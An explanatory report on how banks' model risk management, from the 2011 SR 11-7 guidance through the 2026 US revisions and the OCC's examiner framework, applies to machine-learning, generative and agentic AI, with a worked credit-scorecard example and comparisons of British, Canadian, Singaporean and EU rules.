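# How financial firms' model risk management copes with AI

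## How financial firms manage model risk

Banks, insurers and investment firms use model risk management (MRM) to control the models they rely on. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates used in decisions, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the capital a bank needs to survive a recession. Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a wrong model, or on a sound model used for the wrong purpose. Under MRM, a firm lists its models, ranks them by the harm they could cause, has them tested by people who did not build them, monitors them in use, and audits the whole process.

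Model risk management developed around statistical models. Firms now also use AI systems that write text, talk to customers and carry out tasks, and they have to decide whether their existing procedures can cover these systems too.

### Why banks came to have it

Trading desks were early users of formal models, and in 1996 international capital rules let banks use their own models to calculate the capital their trading required. Brown, McGourty and Schuermann (2015), in *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis*, point out that the term "model risk" does not appear in those rules. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed. In a typical trade, the fund held corporate bonds and bet against US government bonds as a hedge, which works as long as the two move together. The fund assumed a correlation of about 96 per cent, which implied monthly volatility of 8.1 per cent. At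 a correlation of 85 per cent, volatility would have been 19.2 per cent, more than twice as high, and the actual correlation had been as low as 75 per cent in 1992.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, described similar problems in *Model Validation* (2000). In several cases, managers had relied on wrong price or exposure estimates, or read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences for their banks. The OCC told banks to get an independent review of a model's logic, compare the model with others, and compare its predictions with what later happened.

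In the years before the financial crisis, banks valued bundles of loans with the Gaussian copula, a formula that links the losses on separate loans through a fixed correlation. Brown and colleagues describe a subprime mortgage security with one slice only 0.7 per cent wide, so its rating assumed that losses could be forecast to within a fraction of a percentage point. Specialists knew the formula's weaknesses. The Stanford economist Darrell Duffie told investment banks that it was unsuitable for valuation or risk management, but they kept using it. Banks' models of their own capital needs also performed badly. Of 16 institutions that had published such estimates, a quarter lost at least one and a half times the estimated amount in their worst year.

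Brown and colleagues, who worked at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, sketched this history without testing cause and effect. Duffie's warning is probably its most telling detail. If the flaw was already known, more testing would not have helped much; the banks lacked someone with the authority to act on the result.

### The shared vocabulary of 2011

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) extended supervisory guidance from validation to the whole life of a model. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps most of the vocabulary.

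Under the 2011 definition, a model is any quantitative method or system that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to input data and produces quantitative estimates. It has one component that takes in data and assumptions, one that calculates, and one that reports the result in a form managers can use. The inputs may be based entirely on expert judgement, but the output has to be quantitative. This requirement matters a good deal for AI systems that produce prose.

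The Federal Reserve and OCC attribute model risk to two main causes. A model may contain errors anywhere from its theory to its data to its code, or people may misuse a model that works, typically by applying it to a product, market or period it wasn't designed for. Because of the second cause, a firm has to know who is using a model and for what, as well as test the model itself.

The guiding principle is effective challenge, which means critical review by people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. These reviewers need incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer lacks the incentive if their bonus depends on the product's launch, the competence if they are a generalist faced with unfamiliar mathematics, and the influence if the business ignores their memos. Duffie, as an outsider, was roughly in this last position.

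The agencies divided MRM into three parts. *Development, implementation and use* covers the model's purpose, its data, its builders' own tests and how managers apply its results. *Validation* is testing of the model by people independent of its builders, before first use and periodically afterwards. *Governance* covers policies, the allocation of duties, documentation, audit and the model inventory, which lists the firm's models with their owners, purposes and status.

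The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a booklet for bank examiners, describes the three lines of defence that many banks use to divide the duties. The first line is the business that owns the risk. The second is the risk function that checks it, which usually includes the validators. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two. In practice, the lines are less separate. The OCC warned that developers and validators tend to have very similar skills and to consult one another informally, which can weaken the independence that the separation is meant to provide.

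Firms rank their models by complexity and by materiality (how much money or how many customers depend on the model). The rank, or tier, determines how strictly the firm checks each one.

### One scorecard through the cycle

A credit scorecard shows the cycle under favourable conditions. The bank and its figures here are invented, but the methods are standard ones.

The bank has $2.4 billion of credit card lending and wants a new scorecard to decide which applicants get a card. A scorecard gives points for each answer on the application form or entry in the credit file and adds them up, with a higher total here meaning lower risk. An applicant might get 55 points for using less than 30 per cent of their existing credit limits and 10 for using more than 90 per cent. Before the work starts, the head of card lending, who will be the model's owner, enters it in the inventory as CC-014. The entry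 lists the purpose (new card applications from individuals), the inputs, the output (a score from 300 to 850) and the permitted use (accept or decline). It also prohibits using the score to set credit limits.

Bank policy puts any model that is used to guide more than $1 billion of lending in tier 1 of three, however simple its mathematics. Tier 1 models require full validation before use, quarterly monitoring, an annual review and a complete re-validation every three years. The annual review matches the minimum that the Federal Reserve and OCC set in 2011, but they let banks decide how often to do a complete re-validation.

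**Development.** The developers take 60,000 past accounts and call an account "bad" if the customer fell 90 days behind within two years. That gives 2,400 bad accounts and 57,600 good ones. They add 15,000 applicants whom the bank turned down. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter whose text dates from 2007, gives a normal minimum of 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, so this sample is more than large enough. Leaving out the rejected applicants would bias the sample towards people whom earlier lending staff liked, but the bank never saw how the rejected applicants would have repaid. The developers therefore estimate how they would have behaved, a step called reject inference. The bank cannot check the assumptions behind these estimates without lending to people it would otherwise refuse.

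The developers set aside 18,000 of the accounts, build the scorecard on the other 42,000, and then score the 18,000. They measure how well the scorecard separates good accounts from bad with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a random ordering and 1 for a perfect one. The coefficient is 0.52 on the accounts used to build the scorecard and 0.50 on the others, so the scorecard does not work only on the data it was built from. They propose a cut-off score of 600, which would accept 62 per cent of applicants, and forecast that 3.0 per cent of the accepted accounts will go bad.

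**Independent validation.** A validation team in the risk function now spends six weeks reviewing the model. Brown and colleagues reported that validation took four to eight weeks for the stress-test models of large US banks. Validation has three core elements.

*Conceptual soundness* is whether the model's design suits its purpose. The validators read the documentation, ask why the scorecard uses each of its twelve characteristics, and shift the inputs slightly to see whether scores jump. They also compare the sample with the bank's plans and find that almost none of the 60,000 accounts came from a price-comparison website, although the bank intends to take applications through one.

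*Outcomes analysis* compares forecasts with what happened. The validators take 20,000 accounts that were opened in the year after the developers' sample ended and would have passed the cut-off. The scorecard predicts 600 bad accounts among them, but there were 660. If the forecast were right, there would be a 95% chance of a count between about 553 and 647, though this range is too narrow because it treats defaults as independent. The difference is still probably not due to chance. Nearly all of it comes from the 3,000 accounts with scores from 600 to 619, where the scorecard predicts 180 bad accounts and there were 235.

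The developers' own test could not have revealed this, because the accounts they held back came from the same period as the accounts they used to build the model. Supervisors therefore also ask for back-testing, which compares the model's predictions with outcomes from a period not used in development. The FDIC already expected both tests in 2007, and in 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that testing on a held-out sample is no substitute for back-testing.

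The *ongoing monitoring* element runs after launch, but the validators decide at this stage what it will measure. The outcome of a new account takes two years to learn, so they also choose an early sign, the share of accounts that are 30 days late after six months, which they expect to be 1.4 per cent. They also have the bank compare the scorecard each quarter with a benchmark, the score that a credit bureau sells. The benchmark is only another prediction, so a disagreement does not prove the scorecard wrong, but somebody has to explain it.

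The bureau's score is also a model, and the bank cannot see its formula. The 2011 guidance still called for the bank to validate its own use of such a product, relying more on benchmarking and on tests of how the output responds to changed inputs. Wide use by other banks does not remove the need for this validation. The OCC observed in 2000 that banks that properly validated vendors' models often found material errors in them.

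**Conditions of approval.** The validators recommend approval on three conditions. The bank must raise the cut-off to 620 until the developers have corrected the weak band. It must not use the scorecard for applicants from the comparison website until it has tested it on them. Lending staff who overrule a score must record why, because frequent overrides, or overrides that keep turning out right, suggest that the model needs rebuilding. The head of card lending objects to the first condition, which would cut the acceptance rate from 62 per cent to about 53. This objection tests whether the bank has effective challenge. The validators' pay does not depend on card sales, and their head reports to the chief risk officer, as at about half of the roughly two dozen large banks that Brown and colleagues informally surveyed. The model risk committee upholds the condition.

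**Drift.** Applicants change over time, and the bank tracks the change with the population stability index (PSI). Analysts divide scores into bands and compare each band's share of current applicants, *a*, with its share at launch, *e*:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

At launch, each of five bands holds 20 per cent of applicants. Fifteen months later, a rival lender has closed its card business and its customers are applying to the bank instead. The shares are now 36, 25, 17, 12 and 10 per cent, from the lowest band to the highest, which gives a population stability index (PSI) of 0.22. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) cites a rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. The bank has set its trigger for re-validation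 at 0.20 because so much lending depends on this model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) discusses a proposal for a related measure that follows the same logic, in which a lender should tolerate less change the more it stands to lose from an inaccurate scorecard.

These thresholds are fairly crude conventions. In the 2022 simulations, one shift produced an average PSI above 0.25, but 27.5 per cent of the simulated samples fell below that threshold, so a bank looking at a single sample could easily have missed the shift. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) instead proposes a formal statistical test with known error rates. The PSI also measures only whether the applicants have changed, so the re-validation has to check whether the predictions have got worse.

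The bank finds that the scorecard still ranks borrowers correctly, since low scorers fall behind more often than high scorers, but 2.1 per cent of new accounts are 30 days late after six months, compared with the expected 1.4 per cent. The bank could narrow its market, build a new scorecard, or move the cut-off. The FDIC described moving the cut-off as one of the most common remedies and often the easiest. The bank raises the cut-off to 640 immediately and orders a new scorecard. It will run the old and new scorecards side by side for a time, compare both with actual outcomes, and retire the old one, CC-014, only if the new one does better.

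**Internal audit.** The auditors check that the validation happened on time, that the validators were competent and independent, that the bank met the conditions, and that the inventory is complete and accurate. They do not repeat the validation itself. In this case they find that the marketing department has been using the score to set credit limits, the one use the inventory forbids. This is the second kind of model risk, misuse, and not the result of an error in the scorecard. The auditors report it to the board.

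### Machine learning, generative AI and agents

The scorecard stays fixed until somebody changes it, a person can read how it assigns points, and every account it scores eventually turns out good or bad. AI systems lack at least one of these properties.

In a *machine-learning model*, an algorithm works out the relationships in the data with little or no human intervention. The scorecard's developers chose its twelve characteristics and can justify each, whereas a machine-learning credit model may combine hundreds of variables through thousands of small rules that no person wrote. The output of a machine-learning model is usually still a number, such as a probability of default or fraud, so the model fits the 2011 definition fairly easily. In 2021 the OCC listed banks' uses of AI, including fraud detection, credit underwriting, trading, monitoring customers for money laundering, and robo-advice,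 which is automated investment advice given directly to clients.

*Generative AI* produces text, code or other content. In finance this mostly means large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. This lets them answer questions, summarise contracts and draft letters, though they can word the answer to the same question differently each time. Firms often buy access to a model from an outside developer, which puts them in the same position as the bank with the bureau's score. Staff use these systems to search and summarise documents, write code and prepare replies to customers, while chatbots answer customers directly. The OCC already listed chatbots in 2021, before the current language models had spread, and many chatbots of that generation followed scripts.

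An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that plans steps, uses software tools and takes actions. Its errors can have more direct consequences than a chatbot's because it can pay a refund itself, rather than only give a customer wrong information about one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, describes agents that move funds, send messages, edit records and run code over many steps, with limited or deferred human review. The paper is theoretical and assumes that such agents are used in customer operations, payments, code deployment and data handling, so it isn't evidence of how common these uses are.

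Firms rely heavily on people to contain such mistakes, in two easily confused arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. For example, an employee reads the agent's proposed refund and clicks to release it. Some lenders have long done this with scorecards, by sending applicants whose scores fall near the cut-off to a member of staff. With a *human on the loop*, the agent pays refunds by itself while a person monitors it as it runs and has both the authority and the practical means to intervene. An employee who may stop the agent but sees its payments only in the next morning's report lacks the practical means.

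Software can do some of the same work. A *guardrail* is a filter or rule outside the model that blocks or changes its inputs, outputs or actions. A *runtime control* checks each action while the system runs, whereas validation before launch checks the system as a whole. A block on any refund above $200 is both a guardrail and a runtime control.

### Three choices

Suppose the bank with the scorecard now wants a customer chatbot. It has three ways to govern it.

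A firm can *maintain* its existing model risk management (MRM) and apply it unchanged to a chatbot. The firm gives the chatbot an inventory number, an owner and a risk tier. Validators test it against the usual three elements before launch, and the firm then monitors it and reviews it annually.

A firm can *adapt* MRM by keeping its structure and changing its methods. It keeps the inventory, the tiers, the independent validators and the audit. Instead of back-testing against defaults, the validators might have trained staff grade several thousand sample conversations, and runtime controls might do part of what the annual review used to do.

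Alternatively, the firm can govern the chatbot under a separate framework, with its own policy, register and approving committee, and apply model risk management only to models that produce estimates.

The last two can be hard to tell apart, since a separate framework may borrow most of its parts from MRM. A workable test is which policy applies and who can refuse approval. A firm could also take different approaches to different AI systems, such as maintaining MRM for a machine-learning credit model, adapting it for a chatbot and writing a new framework for agents.

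Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice. Rule texts establish what supervisors expect of a firm, but not whether meeting the expectation prevents harm. Theoretical argument can identify which step of validation fails when one of its assumptions does, but finding out how often this happens in a working bank requires evidence from inside firms. Surveys and roundtables cover many firms, though respondents decide what to disclose and may describe their firm's policy even when its practice differs. Supervisors and auditors can examine firms' files, but they usually publish only selected findings, with the names removed. Accounts by individual firms give the most detail on how controls fit together, but firms seldom volunteer information about controls that worked less well than they hoped.

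Experiments can isolate the effect of a single control, such as a human reviewer, which nothing else on this list does well. But they are less realistic, because the participants may not be bank staff and don't risk losing customers. Recorded failures (complaints, enforcement cases and reported incidents) show that a given harm can occur. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody publishes the number of conversations or payments that went right, and firms don't disclose most of the mistakes they catch in time.

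## What supervisors' rules say about AI models

Supervisors disagree on whether firms should keep using their existing model risk management for AI, adapt it, or build something separate. The US banking agencies kept it for conventional AI but excluded generative AI and agents. Britain and Canada apply one set of rules to all models, including AI, while Singapore has written guidelines specifically for AI and the European Union regulates particular uses of it. The texts don't show whether any of these approaches works.

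### The American guidance gets narrower

In SR 26-2, their April 2026 guidance, the three federal banking agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The word "complex" is new. The definition also newly excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The OCC repeats both exclusions in its covering bulletin. The agencies apparently wanted fewer systems to count as models, according to a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

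The credit card scorecard CC-014 is almost certainly still a model because its developers derived the points statistically from past defaults, even though applying it takes only addition. A fixed rule that declines every applicant under 18 is not a model. The guidance still covers machine-learning credit models, since the agencies confirm that it applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

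The agencies leave generative and agentic AI out of their principles because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". That would be a good reason not to prescribe detailed tests, but it is a weaker reason to leave the technology out of principles this general, which no longer state how often a bank should validate a model. However, banks tended to treat the 2011 guidance as binding, and if the agencies had included generative AI, some banks might have put every drafting assistant through a full validation.

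The exclusion also depends on a system's technology, not its use. If a bank replaces a machine-learning credit model with a large language model that reads the loan file and returns a probability of default, the guidance no longer covers the system, even though the output is still a quantitative estimate and the lending decision is the same. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the agencies still expect banks to use their general risk management and governance to decide what controls such a system needs. However, the bank no longer has model-specific guidance on what those controls should be.

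For the models that remain in scope, the agencies loosened a good deal:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | No threshold from the Federal Reserve or OCC; the FDIC set $1 billion in 2017 | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks with unusual model risk |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No set frequency |
| Independence of validators | Detailed, including how to pay them | Enough independence to stay objective |
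| Board | Approves MRM policy and reviews it annually | No specific duties, only clear roles and accountability |
| Vendors' models | Evidence from the developer, independent validation, contingency plans | An understanding of the model, monitoring and outcomes analysis |

The agencies were more specific than before about materiality. A model's materiality now depends on its purpose and its exposure, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio the model affects. Models that serve regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. If a bank finds a model immaterial, it may only need to list it and watch for signs that it is becoming material. A bank with 900 models could concentrate its validators on the few dozen material ones, which is sensible if it has judged materiality correctly. The OCC also withdrew its 2021 examiners' booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining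 credit scoring models, so examiners have less detailed guidance to work from.

None of this is enforceable. The 2011 guidance was also formally non-binding, but it referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations", and banks couldn't be sure what would happen if they departed from it. The OCC now states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. However, under a footnote that Sullivan & Cromwell highlight, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices", that stem from poor management of model risk. The scope of this exception depends on what counts as unsafe or unsound, and two of the agencies narrowed that definition four months later.

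In April the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future". They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argued that a ban on unapproved AI tools is only an instruction, and that a bank that wants to govern them needs auditable evidence that staff obey it. This requires an inventory that covers browser extensions and personal accounts on work devices. Some state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies, which left agents out of their guidance, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, was less worried. In *Bank examiners already have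 a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argued that examiners already had some tools for making sure that banks' AI operates safely.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and uses it to mean AI in general, including ordinary chatbots and fraud detectors. It says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers other AI.

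The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Two components, human oversight and cybersecurity, belong to two pillars each.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if it goes wrong | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents wrong or unauthorised actions | Human oversight; MRM; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
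| Oversight | Who watches it and who answers for it | Governance; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls still work | Testing; documentation; vendor risk; internal audit |

The scorecard's validators would find much of this familiar. A hypothetical AI agent that reads customers' complaints and pays refunds illustrates where the framework differs from ordinary model risk management.

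As with CC-014, the bank begins by writing down what the system is for. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what that record may contain: what the agent is not designed to do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may access, which actions it may take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. An agent's entry needs a list of permissions in addition to the permitted use that a scorecard's entry needed, because an agent with access to the payments system can do things that nobody intended.

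The OCC suggests that a bank may classify AI by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency people have given it and the degree of human oversight, instead of by complexity and materiality. This approach gives less weight to technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Other factors include whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive the data is and what other systems depend on the AI. The OCC attaches an illustrative method for sorting systems into tiers, and examiners may scale their own work in the same way.

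This is probably the most useful idea in the document, but it is hard to reconcile with the April guidance, SR 26-2. A rules-based agent with no statistical theory behind it is not a model under SR 26-2, so a bank following only that guidance would have no reason to put it in the model inventory. Under the November framework, the same agent could rank above most of the systems in the inventory.

The amount of human oversight may depend on the consequences of an AI system's decisions, how autonomous the system is, whether its decisions can be reversed, and how many it makes. Volume is easy to overlook. If the refund agent handles 4,000 complaints a day and a reviewer needs two minutes to approve each decision, keeping a human in the loop takes 133 hours of work a day, or about 19 full-time staff. Most banks would sooner put a human on the loop, to monitor the agent and step in when needed.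 The bank might require prior approval only for refunds above $200 and monitor the rest.

For validation, the OCC comes close to describing how MRM would be adapted, in a component listed on the contents page as "Model Risk Management Extensions". In Morrison Foerster's summary, some MRM principles may be instructive, but the scope, frequency and independence of the work may vary with the potential consequences, how fast the system changes, how much its answers vary between runs, and how much it relies on a vendor's continuously updated model. Frequency has to change, because a vendor may update its model several times between annual reviews. Varying independence is more questionable, because effective challenge depends on it and a bank in a hurry could use this flexibility to let developers check their own agent. However, the OCC adds that uses with higher consequences may warrant more independent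 validation.

Monitoring covers rare events that could do serious harm, as well as average performance. An agent that pays 99.9 per cent of refunds correctly may still pay a single refund several thousand times, and its average accuracy would barely change before the money was gone. The resilience component includes ways to suspend a system and fall back on another process. It also covers agents that do not belong to the bank but reach it through its channels, such as a customer's AI assistant requesting a refund. MRM has no obvious place for these agents because the bank neither built nor bought them.

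The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. If the refund agent pays twice, that is an operational risk, and if a chatbot misstates a borrower's rights, that is a compliance risk. The people who already own each kind of risk manage it, which avoids creating a new committee that understands AI but knows little about lending. But a failure at one vendor could hit the chatbot, the refund agent and the fraud team at once, and each risk owner would see only part of it. The OCC suggests that internal reports may cover such concentrations, but it does not require banks to add up their AI risk. Banks also do not have to set a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk a board is prepared to accept) for AI, although Morrison Foerster's summary lists this as an illustrative step the board may take.

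Almost every item in the framework is qualified with "may" or "could". The OCC says the framework sets no new expectations and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably do so anyway, because a bank that knows what its examiner may ask about will tend to prepare an answer. Morrison Foerster told clients that the framework gives insight into what OCC examiners may consider. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly. It says it prepared the text with the help of AI and had a person review, edit and approve it.

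The framework binds nobody outside the OCC and concerns only the banks the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### What an examiner can do with a finding

If an OCC examiner found that a bank had never tested its customer chatbot, the natural response until recently would have been a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal criticism that goes to the bank's board and that the bank has to correct. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised a rule that limits when examiners can issue MRAs. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), two days before the OCC published its framework. The Federal Reserve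 did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets out the new test. Examiners may issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law. Otherwise the practice has to be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and in addition one of these has to be true:

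- it has already materially harmed the bank's financial condition;
- it could reasonably be expected to do so, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions;
- it could reasonably be expected to present a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which protects depositors when a bank fails.

Future harm must be likely, not just reasonably foreseeable, to count as grounds for finding an "unsafe or unsound practice", which can lead to an enforcement order. Harm means financial losses or damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Reputational damage that does not affect the bank's finances does not count. The exception in the April guidance also depends on this definition.

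Examiners can still make a "supervisory observation" about a lesser weakness, but the bank decides whether to act on it, and management is not expected to show it to the board.

Senators had objected to the proposed version in February 2026, in a complaint on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). They argued that examiners would have to wait until harm was likely, not merely plausible, that the agencies had set no clear expectations for judging what is "material", and that Congress had written such limits into other parts of the same law when it wanted them. The committee's top Democrat later asked regulators to scrap the limits because they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

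The agencies received 36 comments on the proposal and answered the critics in the final rule, OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). Opponents had argued that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble, that the 2008 crisis showed how quickly banks' products can get ahead of written rules, and that the rule would give banks a reason to favour profits over controls. A supporter had complained that a high percentage of findings concerned non-financial risks. The agencies replied that the opponents had not demonstrated the link between weak procedures and financial trouble, and that it did not match the agencies' own supervisory experience. Examiners could still make observations about poor procedures, and could act formally where those procedures met the new test. The agencies also pointed to Silicon Valley Bank and the other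 large banks that failed in March 2023, and attributed those failures to material weaknesses in the banks' financial position. They argued that examiners who spend less time on paperwork have more time to notice a bank that is running out of money.

Neither side in this exchange offered much evidence on whether weak procedures predict losses. For AI, though, the critics' argument seems stronger, because MRM consists mostly of policies, process and documentation, which the rule tells examiners to treat as secondary. Suppose the untested chatbot from the earlier example is used by a hypothetical bank that earns $400 million a year. If the chatbot misstates an early-repayment fee to 6,000 borrowers, compensation at $150 each comes to $900,000. That is about 0.2 per cent of annual profit and would hardly count as material. If the misstatement broke a consumer protection law, the examiner could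 issue an MRA, but only once the violation had actually occurred. An examiner who arrived a month earlier, found that nobody had tested the chatbot and foresaw the mistake could only make an observation.

The agencies' position is stronger for systems that could quickly lose a lot of money. A trading or payments agent with wide permissions and no limit on its transactions might well be expected to cause material harm, so an examiner could criticise the missing limit before any harm occurred. The OCC adds that the threshold for materiality falls as the risks from a bank's complexity and activities rise. Supervisors also have informal influence. In October 2026, six people told reporters Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

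### Britain and Canada keep one set of rules

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, has kept its principles for all models, including AI. The principles are set out in SS1/23, which has been in force since May 2024 and applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. SS1/23 defines a model much as the American guidance of 2011 does, except that it allows the output to be qualitative. The definition therefore clearly covers a large language model that turns a customer's question into a paragraph of advice.

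The PRA asks firms to identify and tier their models, govern them under a named senior manager, develop and use them soundly, validate them independently, and limit the damage where a model is weak. For newer techniques, it suggests that firms may consider unstructured data, how hard a result is to explain, and the potential for bias when they assess complexity. Firms should also consider applying relevant parts of MRM to important rule-based systems that aren't models, a category the American agencies excluded in 2026. On paper, this is the clearest example of the "maintain" choice. But the principles are broad, and a firm would still have to adapt its methods. SS1/23 doesn't explain, for example, how to back-test a model that produces text.

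The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British firms treat customers, and it has so far preferred to apply existing rules to AI rather than write new ones. The main one is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In January 2026 the FCA opened the Mills Review, led by its executive Sheldon Mills, into how AI could change retail finance over the longer term. The review asked, among other things, what happens when AI agents act for consumers and how regulation might need to change. These questions go beyond model risk, because a customer whose own agent picks a bad loan may have been harmed even though every model at the lender worked.

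In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) rewrote its existing model guideline, E-23, with AI in mind instead of creating a separate framework. The new version takes effect in May 2027 and covers federally regulated insurers as well as deposit-taking institutions, which the earlier guideline was for. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. The definition requires only that a model process input data to generate "results" and does not mention quantities, so it covers generative AI. Firms rate each model's risk, considering its autonomy among other factors, and scale their controls to that rating from the model's design to its retirement.

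### Singapore and the European Union write rules for AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, to take effect a year later, and plans to consult further on agents in 2027. In its draft of November 2025, MAS proposed that every kind of financial institution should keep an inventory of its AI and assess each use for impact, complexity and reliance, which includes how much autonomy the firm gives the system. The draft applied to generative AI and agents, and covered data, fairness, explainability, human oversight, vendors, testing, monitoring and changes to a system.

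The MAS guidance is formally separate from MRM, and a firm could satisfy it with a separate AI policy. But its parts come largely from MRM, so a bank could also meet much of it by widening its model inventory. MAS guidelines are not law, and a firm that ignores one commits no offence, but MAS may take the lapse into account when it assesses the firm's overall risk. The American agencies also call their texts guidance, but they have given up taking such lapses into account.

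The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its duties depend on what a system is used for. Two financial uses count as high-risk: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit category exempts fraud detection, and it covers only natural persons, so loans to companies fall outside it. Motor and home insurance are not on the list. The duties for high-risk uses were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

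A firm that develops a high-risk system will need a risk management process, controls on its data, technical documentation, automatic logs, and evidence of accuracy and robustness. It will also have to design the system so that people can oversee it. A lender or insurer that uses the system will have to assign that oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. Banks can meet some of these duties, such as parts of quality management and monitoring, through the internal governance that financial law already requires of them.

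The MRM file for a European version of CC-014 would supply much of the documentation, but not all of it, because MRM mainly protects the bank. A scorecard that predicts defaults accurately and costs the bank nothing could still treat a group of applicants unfairly, and its validators could pass it on all three of their usual elements without checking for unfairness.

### Brokers and insurers in the United States

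American securities brokers and insurers answer to other supervisors. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, told its members in 2024 that its rules are neutral about technology and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A broker that uses a language model to review staff emails should have technology governance policies that cover model risk, data privacy and the model's accuracy. A chatbot's message to a customer counts as the firm's communication, just as a message written by a person does. FINRA's 2026 oversight report added a discussion of AI agents that may act without human approval or beyond what the user intended, through steps that are hard to audit. In effect, FINRA treats AI mainly as a problem of supervising conduct, with MRM as one component. This suits brokers because the rules already require them to supervise what their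 staff tell clients.

US states supervise insurers individually. In December 2023 their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin (a template that each state may issue), and about half the states had issued it by 2025. The bulletin calls for a written programme covering governance, risk controls, vendors and testing for errors and unfair discrimination. An insurer may run this programme separately or as part of its existing enterprise risk management.

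### One chatbot under four regimes

A bank with subsidiaries in several countries might want a single chatbot for personal loans. The chatbot would run on an outside developer's large language model and explain interest rates, fees and the documents an applicant needs. It would not have access to anyone's credit file, and if a customer asked whether the bank would accept them, it would pass the question to an employee.

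| Regime | What the chatbot is | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| United States (OCC) | Generative AI, outside SR 26-2 | General risk management applies; examiners may use the November framework |
| United Kingdom (PRA) | A model, if the bank is within SS1/23 | Inventory, tier, independent validation and monitoring; the FCA's Consumer Duty applies as well |
| Singapore (MAS) | A use of AI, whether or not it is a model | AI inventory, an assessment of materiality, and controls to match, once the guidelines take effect |
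| European Union | An AI system, but not a high-risk one | Customers must know that they are dealing with AI; general consumer law applies |

The bank could run one set of controls that satisfied all four, and the British subsidiary would probably set the standard for validation. The bank would still need to keep a record of its reasoning for each classification, because a small change to the product can change one classification without affecting the others.

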